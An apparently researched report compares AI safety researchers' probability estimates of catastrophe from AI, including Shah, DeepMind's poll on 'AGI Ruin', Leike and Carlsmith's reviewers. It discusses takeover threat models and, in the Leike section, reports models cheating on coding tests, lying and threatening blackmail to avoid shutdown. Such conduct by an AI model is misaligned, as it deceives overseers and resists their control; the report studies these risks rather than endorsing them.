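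Adam Gleave, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave an estimate in 2019, in the same series of interviews as Christiano. He put the chance that AI safety is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position suggests at about 10%. In that caricature, any design that doesn't rest on mathematical principles is unsafe. This is an estimate of difficulty, so the chance of catastrophe could be higher if people might also fail at a moderately hard problem, or lower if they might solve a very hard one or refuse to build the system. Gleave said he would worry more if there were more of an arms race between developers, or solid evidence that trained systems develop their own goals. This report has no later figure from him that would show whether either of these changed his estimate.

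Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, wrote about particular disasters rather than the total risk. His *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (November 2023) describes four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including a cyberattack by a system that copies itself and the misuse of AI to make pathogens. None of the four is likely on its own, but their combined risk could still be low or substantial. If the scenarios are independent, the combined risk is about 8% if each has a 2% chance and about 48% if each has a 15% chance.

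### People who became more hopeful

Some of the new optimism came with shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's motives. According to the theory, a trained system ends up with many partial motives that different situations activate, rather than one overriding goal. Its supporters think experience forms human values in a similar way. If they are right, an AI could come to care about several of the things people care about, and a small error in training would not necessarily replace them all with a single alien aim.

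Quintin Pope, one of the researchers who developed the theory, put his "current estimate of doom" at around 5% in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (March 2023). He works in the field, and wrote the post because he had seen complaints that optimists didn't engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. This was the first estimate he published. The word "current" suggests that it may once have been different, but it could have been higher or lower.

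*Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023) shows a clearer fall, though it was written by a blogger who followed the field rather than a researcher at one of its organisations. In February 2023 the blogger put the chance that AI will kill everyone this century at 7%, down from estimates that had fluctuated between about 10% and 40% over the previous decade. The review discusses shard theory among the developments that mattered. The blogger had become a bit more optimistic "in the past year or so", which covers most of 2022, the year Yudkowsky published his essay on dying with dignity.

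The size of the fall depends on the starting point, since a drop from 40% to 7% would be large but one from 10% to 7% could be noise. The author conceded that such wide fluctuations were a sign of confusion and that a little evidence was enough to move the estimate a lot. But the author explicitly said the change was towards optimism, while also becoming more nervous about how close human-level AI was.

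Optimism at that time extended beyond supporters of shard theory. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* (January 2023), by an Anthropic employee, reports that efforts to understand the inside of neural networks were going much better than the author had expected.

| Who | Date and question | Figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2019, 2021: expected loss from failure to align AI | 10%, then 10–20% | Steady, with a small rise that he mentioned but did not quantify |
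| Christiano | April 2023: takeover by AI that humans build | 15% | Steady, after converting it to an expected loss |
| Christiano | April 2023: humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% | First publication |
| Shlegeris | 2020: catastrophe from AI | 50% | Unknown |
| Hubinger | No estimate | – | Unknown |
| Gleave | 2019: safety is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view | 10% | Unknown |
| Steinhardt | November 2023: four separate scenarios | None likely on its own | Unknown |
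| Pope | March 2023: "doom" | About 5% | First publication |
| Author of *Review of AI Alignment Progress* | February 2023: AI kills everyone this century | 7%, from 10–40% | Lowered (an observer, not a researcher in this group) |

None of these estimates dates from 2025 or 2026, so the table doesn't show whether the same people have since changed their minds. More recently, *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* describes some people becoming more optimistic, though its author finds their reasons weak. These optimists point out that Anthropic's model Claude is nice and can do some moral philosophy. The author replies that this doesn't address Hubinger's worry that long training on extended tasks, combined with a system's reflection on itself, will produce misaligned goals.

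The author nevertheless admits to trusting current models a great deal, mostly because they cannot yet seize power. That kind of optimism could disappear quickly as models improve, even if nobody learns anything new about how hard alignment is.

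## Safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

No safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic gave figures showing a clear rise in 2021 or 2022, and few gave any figures. The encyclopedia article *P(doom)* dates the term's prominence to 2023, after GPT-4's release, so few people were asking company staff for a number before then. The useful evidence is a series of estimates from Rohin Shah, an anonymous poll of DeepMind's alignment team, and an essay by OpenAI's Jan Leike explaining why he was optimistic.

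### Shah's estimates

Shah was a PhD student at Berkeley when he gave his first estimate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from 6 August 2019, he guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists (people who give priority to the long-run future). He expected AI to develop gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would fix the causes.

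His later figures answer different questions:

| Date | What Shah was estimating | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Extinction by AI working against people, without extra effort from longtermists | About 10% |
| 2020 | The same kind of risk, with that effort | About 5% |
| Later in 2020 | A revision of the 5% | About 9% |
| After April 2021 | Carlsmith's six premises, with a deadline of 2070 | 3%, adjusted to about 4% |
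| Spring 2023 | Misalignment going badly | Anything from 1% to 50% is "justifiable" |
| December 2025 | Catastrophic misalignment | No number; plausible but unlikely |

He nearly doubled his estimate within 2020, from 5% to 9%, though comparing only the first and third figures would suggest that he had become slightly more hopeful. When he gave the 5%, he mentioned that it assumed a gradual takeoff and that he kept forgetting to say so. The increase to 9% came from scenarios with sudden jumps, so part of it may reflect a possibility he had left out before.

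In comments on a forum post about the 2019 interview, Shah warned readers not to take the 90% too seriously. He said he might have answered 80% or 95% at another time of day, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. That range implies a risk of 5% to 20%, and his figures from 2020 and 2021 are inside it or just below it.

Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, who wrote the post, had called Shah's 90% unusually high. A commenter asked for evidence that other safety researchers were more worried, and pointed out that a 10% risk is enough to bring someone into the field. Bergal replied that it was an impression from conversations, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. The August 2020 survey partly supports Bergal. Its median estimate of the risk in a world with no directed effort to prevent catastrophe was 25%. That scenario is closer to what Shah was asked about, but the estimate also covered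 many kinds of disaster that he had left out.

By May 2022 Shah was at DeepMind. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), a collection of the team's posts, lists a job advertisement that he co-wrote that month. His next public estimate was a range of 1% to 50%, in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an interview from spring 2023. He thought that nobody had good reason to be confident about how hard alignment would be. He said his numbers had been more consistent in the past because people asked so often that he had started repeating himself instead of estimating afresh. The range includes his old 10% but also much higher figures, such as 40%, so we can't tell from the interview whether he had changed his mind.

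The programme's host, Rob Wiblin, interviewed Shah again on 4 December 2025, when Shah led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Shah still thought the arguments for catastrophe were good enough to justify working on the problem, but too weak to make him expect catastrophe by default. For example, he thought a company might accidentally train a system to deceive people, but if the training tasks lasted a week at most, he expected the system to learn to seek rewards within that week rather than form the long-term goals that would make seizing power worthwhile. He didn't think the good behaviour of current systems was strong evidence about how superhuman ones would behave.

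Nothing in this record suggests that Shah became more pessimistic in 2021 or 2022. However, it includes no figure from 2022, and the numbers are so rough that a modest change would be hard to detect.

### The DeepMind team's poll

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 claims about why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated how far they agreed with each claim. Their colleague Victoria Krakovna posted the results on 12 August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, with a note that the opinions didn't represent DeepMind or all of its safety researchers.

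| Reaction | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most accepted | 9 | A misaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training a system on a goal does not make it pursue that goal; a system that plans hard towards a goal will tend to resist correction |
| Most rejected | 4 | Survival requires a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI; a world that survives would already have a plan |
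| Most disputed | 16 | The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI; abilities will generalise further than alignment; an AI's concepts will be utterly alien |

The other 14 claims are not on any of these lists.

The other two claims the team mostly rejected were about other researchers. Yudkowsky had written that people confuse two approaches to alignment (building an AI that people can correct, and building one that can safely run things by itself), but the respondents didn't see much of this confusion. He had also written that he did not know how to train others to notice fatal problems unprompted. Most respondents thought that someone could make progress without having come up with all the arguments alone.

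Respondents often accepted a claim as worded but not the degree of danger it implied. One mostly agreed that some problems would naturally appear first in dangerous settings, but called this "misleadingly true", because researchers can create similar examples earlier. Another accepted that catching a system planning to kill people would not tell anyone how to build a safe one, but thought such a discovery would massively change the debate about the risk. According to the post, two ratings would have been better, one for the statement and one for what it implies about risk.

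The team was therefore much closer to Yudkowsky on what could go wrong than on whether people could prevent it. Nobody had to give a probability, and the ratings can't stand in for one. Take two respondents who both think that a misaligned superintelligence, once built, would take over with 95% probability. One expects companies to cooperate and puts the chance that anybody builds one at 10%, while the other puts it at 60%:

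- 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 10%
- 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

Both would accept the claim about takeover. They would differ on cooperation, which is one of the claims that divided the team.

A forum commenter later inferred from the poll that at least a couple of team members probably put the odds of catastrophe above 50%. That may be right, but the published tables can't confirm it because they sort the answers to each claim from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't match one person's answers across claims. The eight answers also weren't fully independent, since several comments refer to Christiano's reply to the same list, which had come out that June.

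When Krakovna later reviewed the post, she had not repeated the poll but expected the pattern of answers to be the same or to have shifted slightly towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. She was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, and found language models surprisingly unlike the single-minded planners described in the pessimistic arguments. She had hoped other groups would run the same poll, but apparently none did, so there are no matching answers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

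Besides Shah, Krakovna is the only member of the team with an individual estimate. In AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she gives about a 10% chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years. This excludes later extinction and catastrophes that people survive, so her estimate for existential catastrophe overall could be a good deal higher. It is also her first published estimate, so there is no earlier one to compare it with.

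### Leike's optimism at OpenAI

Leike led alignment research at OpenAI when he published *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* on 5 December 2022, eight months after Yudkowsky's essay on dying with dignity. OpenAI planned to train systems on human feedback, use AI to help people judge the results, and eventually hand much of the alignment research to AI.

Leike gave five reasons for optimism, beginning with developments that had changed his mind. A few years earlier, he wrote, the likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch in games and knew almost nothing about human values. Language models already contain a great deal of that knowledge and are fairly easy to train to behave better. The experiments had also gone better than he expected. He had once thought it reasonably likely that training on human preferences would not work, but it did. With about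 50,000 human comparisons, OpenAI improved people's ratings by an amount he considered equal to making the model more than 100 times larger.

His second reason was that researchers don't have to solve the whole problem themselves. They need a system that is good enough at alignment research to make faster progress than they can, and aligned enough for that one job. It could work without internet access, long-term memory or goals of its own.

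That plan depends on his third reason, that checking research is easier than producing it. His evidence included an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept one. Some of that agreement could be luck, which weakens the evidence. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Leike admitted that checking gets much harder if the author is trying to hide something. It might be easier to rewrite a program than to find a flaw that a hostile AI had planted in it.

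The last two reasons were that his team could measure its progress and improve step by step, and that language models would become clever enough to do the research. But he cautioned that current systems were not yet smarter than people, so success with them was like winning a game "on easy mode", and researchers could still fail with smarter systems.

The essay shows that Leike had become more optimistic, but not by how much. MIRI's statement that it had become increasingly pessimistic also doesn't show the size of the change. Both drew on the years when language models were improving quickly.

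A person can also be optimistic about a plan and still give a fairly high estimate of catastrophe. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike thought the approach was "pretty likely" to work. If that means 70%, it has a 30% chance of failing, and someone who expected most failures to end in catastrophe would give an estimate close to the 2021 median for misalignment among staff outside MIRI.

Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and his level of concern has varied. In *Alignment is not solved*, published on 22 January 2026, he recalls being "pretty nervous" earlier in 2025. New models, trained much more heavily by trial and error, were cheating on programming tests and lying, and most of those he lists would blackmail people to avoid being switched off. He now thinks the internal memo he wrote about this aged badly. Later models did much better in tests where one AI tried to provoke them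 into misbehaving and another judged the results, and he describes himself as more optimistic than ever.

Leike still considers the central problem of aligning systems whose work people can no longer understand unsolved. He hopes to leave it to an AI that does research about as well as a human and whose work people could still check. A reader objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike's essay does not address this objection.

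### Anthropic and other staff

Less evidence exists for Anthropic. None of its founders' statements described here gives a probability from 2021 or 2022.

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, later declined to give an official distribution for the company. He said some colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic, but thought their views averaged out to roughly a uniform prior, which treats every level of difficulty in making AI safe, from trivial to impossible, as about equally likely. This doesn't give a single estimate of catastrophe. If humanity can cope with the easiest two-thirds of the range, the chance of failure is about 33%, and if it can cope with the easiest nine-tenths, the chance is 10%.

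Evan Hubinger is probably among the more worried. A forum commenter recalled that he had been at 80% about a year earlier but did not say what question Hubinger was answering, so the figure is a poor baseline. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for Anthropic colleagues, Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he considers the problem as a whole hard and unsolved. Leike was among the colleagues he thanked for comments, and the two largely agree about current models and what is still unsolved.

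Richard Ngo worked on forecasting the abilities and risks of advanced AI on OpenAI's governance team. According to the podcast Manifold, he has resigned and now works independently. His statements described here don't include two comparable figures, so we can't tell whether his estimate changed.

### Staff turnover

Team averages can mislead because people kept changing jobs. The online profile *Jan Leike* lists seven former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021, including Olah, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. Christiano also left OpenAI early that year.

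Suppose ten people work on safety at a company. Six put the chance of AI catastrophe at 15% and four put it at 40%, so their average is 25%. If the four more worried people leave to start a rival, the old company's average falls to 15% and the rival's starts at 40%, though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who looked only at the old company would think its staff had become more optimistic. If the six less worried people had left instead, the staff would seem to have become more pessimistic.

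In Bensinger's May 2021 survey, OpenAI's staff gave a mean estimate of only 21% for risk from misalignment. Several people had left OpenAI before the survey, so the figure excludes their views. Nobody knows how staff would have answered the same question in early 2020, or whether those who left were more worried than those who stayed.

If the recollection of Hubinger's 80% estimate is right, his move from MIRI to Anthropic would have made Anthropic's average more pessimistic. It would have left MIRI's average about the same, since MIRI's respondents in 2021 also averaged 80%.

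### Incentives to give a low or a high figure

A researcher who says that advanced AI will probably destroy the world has to explain why they work for a company that is building it. They can avoid the question by giving a low estimate, or none. Self-selection can also lower the estimates that safety teams report, without any dishonesty, because people who are nearly certain of catastrophe are less likely to take the job.

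Safety teams also face pressure to give higher estimates, because staff and computing power are easier to ask for if the danger is large. Self-selection raises estimates too, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. One forum commenter compared worry among alignment researchers to belief in God among theologians.

Laboratory staff don't seem to have given low figures mainly because of their employment. Shah gave his 10% and 5% before he worked at DeepMind, and Leike has expressed optimism at two rival companies. Leike's 2022 essay is weaker evidence than Shah's figures, since he was defending his own team's plan and hoped to win over critics. The poll's respondents were anonymous to the public, which should have made it easier to be candid, though their colleagues might have recognised some of the comments.

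Both pressures existed both before and after 2021, so they should distort the level of people's estimates more than the changes in them. But they could also hide a change, since a researcher who privately went from 10% to 30% in 2022 could have kept saying 10% or stopped answering. The lack of publicly raised estimates at the laboratories is therefore only moderate evidence that their staff held steady.

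Some people who work for AI companies voice concern in general terms. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, warns that without better alignment techniques, letting AI systems build their own successors would mean "rolling very scary dice". Boaz Barak of OpenAI argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models are becoming better aligned, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Neither passage gives a probability.

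Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. When Fortune (2026) asked how likely extinction was, Ibrahim answered "It's not zero" and said that anything more would be a guess. That answer is consistent with an estimate of 0.1% or of 60%.

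## Twelve reviewers of one argument

Open Philanthropy asked readers of Carlsmith's report to assign their own probabilities to its six premises, so their answers show which premises they disagreed about and by how much. The twelve whose reviews are public estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at between 0.00002% and more than 77%. Some of the lowest estimates are low because the reviewer thought one or two premises were almost impossible. But two reviewers who gave every premise at least 15% still reached estimates that differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

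### How the foundation collected the reviews

Reviewers got the draft report and a questionnaire, which asked for objections at every stage, a rough probability for each premise given the earlier ones, and an overall estimate. Carlsmith wrote replies into some of the completed reviews. His *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* appeared on 16 December 2021 with ten reviews, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's, which gives his views as of about July 2021. Eli Lifland's review is dated 30 September 2022, and Carlsmith added Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make the review public.

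The foundation chose some reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed objections, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Others were thoughtful people from various backgrounds, and a few came through the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. A commenter who remarked on the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers was told that their reactions hadn't been the priority. Because the foundation sought both high and low estimates, the balance between them is a poor guide to opinion in the field.

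| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | Main objections to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Above 77% | Expects AI sooner and a much less competent response |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects AI around 2030; doubts that early accidents will give useful warning |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Thinks the report underrates the difficulty of stopping every developer |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wants more on the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI |
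| Neel Nanda | 9% | Thinks the report treats decisions to release AI as too rational |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Somewhat more hopeful about avoiding serious failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Expects AI later; thinks building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects early warnings to prevent serious damage |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Expects people to be able to stop a misaligned system |
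| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Doubts the argument that capable systems tend to seek power |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | Below 0.001% | Thinks the report neglects links between misalignment and human misuse |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts that AI would seek power, or that people would lose theirs permanently |

The median estimate is just under 3%, and seven of the twelve are below Carlsmith's original 5%. The academic's very low figure may partly be a mistake because, according to the published summary, the academic may have misread the last premise.

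### Similar totals with different causes

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave an overall estimate of 2%, but they disagreed on nearly every premise. Wallace put the chance of APS systems (the capable, planning AI systems in Carlsmith's argument) arriving by 2070 at 10%. His other answers multiply to about 17%, if the last premise, for which his answer is missing, is treated as certain. Carlsmith's equivalent figure was 7.9%, so Wallace was more worried than Carlsmith about what such systems would do if they arrived.

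The engineer gave a 90% chance that such AI systems would arrive and an 80% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build. The second figure is higher than Kokotajlo's. The engineer also gave a 90% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to complete loss of control. The total is only 2% because the engineer gave a 10% chance that the damage would reach a trillion dollars. Replacing that 10% with Kokotajlo's 90% raises the total to about 20%.

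If these two reviewers became certain that APS systems were coming by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise from 2% to 17%, and the engineer's from 2.3% to 2.5%.

Thorstad's total of 0.00002% depends on two answers: a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and a 0.5% chance that serious damage would lead to permanent disempowerment. If both were 50%, his total would be about 1.1%, roughly 50,000 times higher. One reader under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* laughed at the total and recommended calibration training. Another replied that very low probabilities aren't wrong in principle, since anyone who considers millions of distinct possibilities must give most of them tiny probabilities. That is fair, but it doesn't show that this possibility should get one.

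### Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, premise by premise

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel are the most useful reviewers to compare because both answered every question and dismissed no premise. Kokotajlo is now a former OpenAI researcher, and Garfinkel's earlier analysis of AI risk arguments had inspired Carlsmith.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Ratios multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible by 2070 | 77% | 30% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
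| Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 14 |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 26 |
| Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 82 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 108 |

Kokotajlo's answers multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%. Their answers to the six questions differ by an average factor of just over two, but because the gaps run in the same direction, they multiply to a factor of 108. Even if Garfinkel accepted Kokotajlo's 75% on the difficulty of building safe systems, their largest disagreement, their final estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 20.

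Garfinkel, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, picked out that premise as the most important point of disagreement. He was least convinced by the report's argument that most goals give a capable planner a reason to seek power. He didn't see how people could accidentally train a helpful assistant to conquer the world. They would have to repeatedly reward many intermediate behaviours, including clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation, without realising what they were doing.

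He compared this to exploding trousers. They are easy to make by putting gunpowder in the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. He thought it was an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is a similarly unnatural failure or more like a plane crash.

Carlsmith replied that he worried less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about their rewarding good behaviour from a system that was only waiting for a chance to seize power. He conceded that this was a fairly specific story. Garfinkel had partly anticipated the reply. He accepted that a system that tries out plans internally might develop dangerous ones without anyone seeing the early attempts, but was unsure how much this should add to the risk.

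Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, accidents bad enough to alarm people but not to end human control. He saw many ways such accidents might never happen, and expected a poor response if they did. He therefore thought misaligned systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably go on to take complete control.

Garfinkel found it hard to judge that step separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy, and some of these would be much more frightening than others. He would have preferred to estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Merging the two premises gives 15% for him and about 86% for Kokotajlo, a ratio of 5.7. With the premises merged, they disagreed slightly more about whether people could keep control of misaligned systems than about how hard it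 would be to build safe ones.

### Whether people could regain control

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's figures for three of the six premises. He lowered the chance of APS systems by 2070 from 65% to 25%, the chance of disempowerment from 40% to 20%, and the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe from 95% to 50%. His total was 0.5%, and it would have been about 1.3% if he had kept Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems by 2070.

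He reasoned that a misaligned system would appear in a world already full of other capable AI systems, which people could use against it. He argued that China and Amazon are also powerful and have goals that differ from other people's, but competition and institutions keep them in check. If people lost control of a system, governments could physically cut off its supply of computing hardware. He thought catastrophe would require either a very sudden leap in ability or many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for years.

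Carlsmith replied that competition between misaligned AI systems would help people only if people could still compete too, using the tools they controlled. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have almost no say in their own future even though no single human has taken over the world and people compete with each other constantly.

Aschenbrenner gave the last premise 50%, partly because he thought that people would tolerate a takeover only by systems whose goals were nearly right, and that an AI might have better values than humans. Carlsmith rejected both reasons, since he expected people to lose control against their will and did not expect an AI to acquire human morality by being intelligent. Their estimates also covered slightly different outcomes, because Aschenbrenner mostly left mild forms of disempowerment out of his 20%.

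Soares and Aschenbrenner drew opposite conclusions from Covid. Soares called the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot and predicted that governments wouldn't even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Aschenbrenner pointed out that authorities had suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and that no country had deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster. He concluded that society is too cautious about new technology and would probably shut down an AI that went wrong.

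Both descriptions can be true, since governments can be strict about vaccines and lax about laboratories, but it matters which of these AI would resemble. Carlsmith found Soares's example fairly compelling, but countered that the public had reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and perhaps threats of war. Soares expected few such warning events, because he thought the range of ability between harmless and unstoppable was narrow.

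### Whether splitting the argument lowers the total

Soares and Kokotajlo shared the suspicion Bensinger had raised under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that a six-step argument produces too low an answer. Soares argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%, so an argument with *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had got 5% from a six-step version and a three-step version, and Soares noticed that this lies between those two results.

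The error can be large when the steps share a common cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and faces two tests. A competent world fails each test 10% of the time, and an incompetent one 90%. The overall chance of failing each test is 50%, but failing the first is strong evidence of incompetence, which raises the chance of failing the second to 82%. The chance of failing both is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 = 41%. A forecaster who treated the tests as independent would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%.

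The reviews allow a rough test, because three people gave more than one estimate:

- Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his stated estimate was 65%.
- Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from quick answers to all six, and thought his real estimate was higher than either.
- Garfinkel's premises gave 0.4%, which surprised him. He would have predicted something closer to 2%.

In every case, the estimate with more stages was lower, as the objection predicts, but this doesn't show which figure was wrong. To reach 65% while keeping his 77% for arrival, Kokotajlo would have needed his other five answers to average about 97%, but they averaged about 89%. He may have been too cautious about each step or too confident about the whole. A direct estimate would also include catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, which could explain some of the gap.

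The effect is also too small to explain why the reviewers disagreed. Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's direct estimates still differ by a factor of more than 30. The effect explains Thorstad's figure even less well, because the bias Soares described comes from answers that stay too near the middle, and Thorstad's figure came from two answers close to zero.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to be true. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Treating this as a single event doesn't make it more likely. He thought the skill was to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to state any common cause, such as general incompetence, as a separate premise.

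He thought three premises were close to the fewest the argument could have: AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also doubted that all the premises were closely connected, since when AI arrives has little to do with how hard it is to align.

Soares wanted people to break survival into steps as well. If survival needs three things, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, it is only 22.5% likely, so the same moderate uncertainty about each step now gives a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith objected that survival might not need all three. His objection is reasonable, but critics can say the same about some of his own premises. In a later forum discussion, for example, a commenter argued that AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

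Lifland's related worry was that asking about one system at a time makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is 36%. He thought people should instead ask how the world could reach a point where nobody will release a dangerous system. Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers mattered, but thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in too many other problems, such as the misuse of AI systems that work as intended.

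Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he too was sympathetic to the possibility of a downward bias, and he told Soares that he was considering a closer link between serious damage and total disempowerment. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 80% would have doubled his original 5% estimate to about 10%.

### The range in 2021 and later figures

The ten reviews in the original collection already ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure above 77%. All ten reviewers had read the same detailed case for concern, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't fully explain the disagreement. They didn't all answer quite the same questions. Soares based his figure on a three-premise version of the argument, applied to his own, broader idea of dangerous AI systems, and Wallace and the anonymous academic each left one premise without a figure. But the other seven gave figures for all six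 premises and still ranged from 0.00002% to 65%. Kokotajlo gave the 65% estimate, so at least one person outside MIRI held a very high estimate before Yudkowsky's essay of April 2022.

Each person answered only once, so the answers can't show whether anyone was becoming more pessimistic. The collection's median rose from 2% to just under 3% only because Lifland and Levinstein joined it.

The clearest later change came from Carlsmith himself, who raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, five months after he published the collection. Deferring to the typical reviewer would have lowered it. Soares gave a figure above 90% that July, but for a broader question.

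Kokotajlo has since told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that there was a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong, according to *AI 2027*, a page from the Japanese company TIMEWELL. That is five points above the estimate in his review, but the wording may cover more than an existential catastrophe by 2070. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, from January 2026, reports that he now expects AI to take longer to start writing code autonomously and speeding up its own development. A delay of a few years would make little difference to an estimate with a deadline of 2070.

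Thorstad has continued to work on the premise he considered least likely. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines mathematical attempts to formalize the claim that AI systems would seek power. Aschenbrenner said he could change his mind if research showed that sudden leaps in ability, or long-lasting deception by many systems at once, were more likely than he thought. It would take a second set of answers to the same questions to know whether he or the remaining reviewers have changed their estimates.

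## The 2022 dispute over how many researchers held high estimates

Yudkowsky's essay of 1 April 2022 led people in and around the field to argue on the forum LessWrong that month about how many other researchers agreed with it. Some thought that mainly Yudkowsky and part of MIRI's staff believed doom was nearly certain, and that the belief had spread because others deferred to them. Another participant guessed that 35% of full-time alignment researchers would put the chance of catastrophe above 80%.

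Someone could accept that 35% of the researchers were pessimistic and still attribute most of their pessimism to deference.

### A lunch and a bet

The participant supported the 35% figure by citing a lunch of 10 to 15 people, all with estimates above 75% and some of them from DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley. If the recollection is accurate, some researchers outside MIRI also held high estimates. But the lunch is weak evidence of how common such estimates were, because worried researchers probably tend to eat with others who share their worries. Anyone at the table who disagreed might also have kept quiet.

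Bensinger had approached about 117 people for his survey in May 2021, which gives a rough size for the field, and 35% of 117 is about 41. Even if everyone at the lunch worked full-time on alignment and would have said more than 80%, another 26 to 31 people would have had to agree with them to reach 35%. The same lunch could easily have happened in a field where only 12% held such views.

Someone who thought 35% was too high offered to bet against it at 2:1. If that meant risking $2 to win $1, the offer made sense only for a person at least two-thirds confident that the true share was lower. The disagreement was serious, but neither side should have been very surprised to lose. To settle the bet, the two sides would have needed a new survey, after first agreeing on who was a full-time alignment researcher and what question to ask.

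### Bensinger's recount

Bensinger's May 2021 survey was the closest thing to data, so he went back to the responses and counted 27 technical researchers with high estimates. The same number of respondents named an employer, but the two groups were not identical.

| Estimate | Technical researchers, out of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 3, at least two of them from MIRI | 11% |
| 80% or more | 5 | 19% |
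| 66% or more | 9 | 33% |

The guess of 35% would have been nearly right for estimates of two-thirds or more, but it was about three times too high for estimates above 80%. If 35% of the field had been above 80% and the 27 respondents were a random sample, we would expect nine or ten such answers, and the chance of finding three or fewer would be about 0.5%. If we also count the two people who answered exactly 80%, the chance of finding five or fewer is about 5%.

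The sample was not random, since people chose whether to reply. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, out of 17 people Bensinger had asked there, so perhaps the recount missed many pessimists. But MIRI was too small for its missing replies to raise the share to 35%. Even if all 17 had given estimates above 80%, about 24 of the other 100 people would have had to do the same. At least 22 of the technical respondents did not list MIRI as their employer, and at most one of those gave an estimate above 80%.

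The sceptics were therefore closer to the truth about how many researchers held near-certain estimates in May 2021. But the argument took place in April 2022, after MIRI had released its bleak discussion with Yudkowsky and several long debates, and just after the essay came out. If a number of researchers outside MIRI had gone from 60% to 85% over the winter, the recount could not have shown it. The lunch might have reflected the change, depending on when it took place, but one lunch could not show whether the guests had changed their minds or had always held high estimates.

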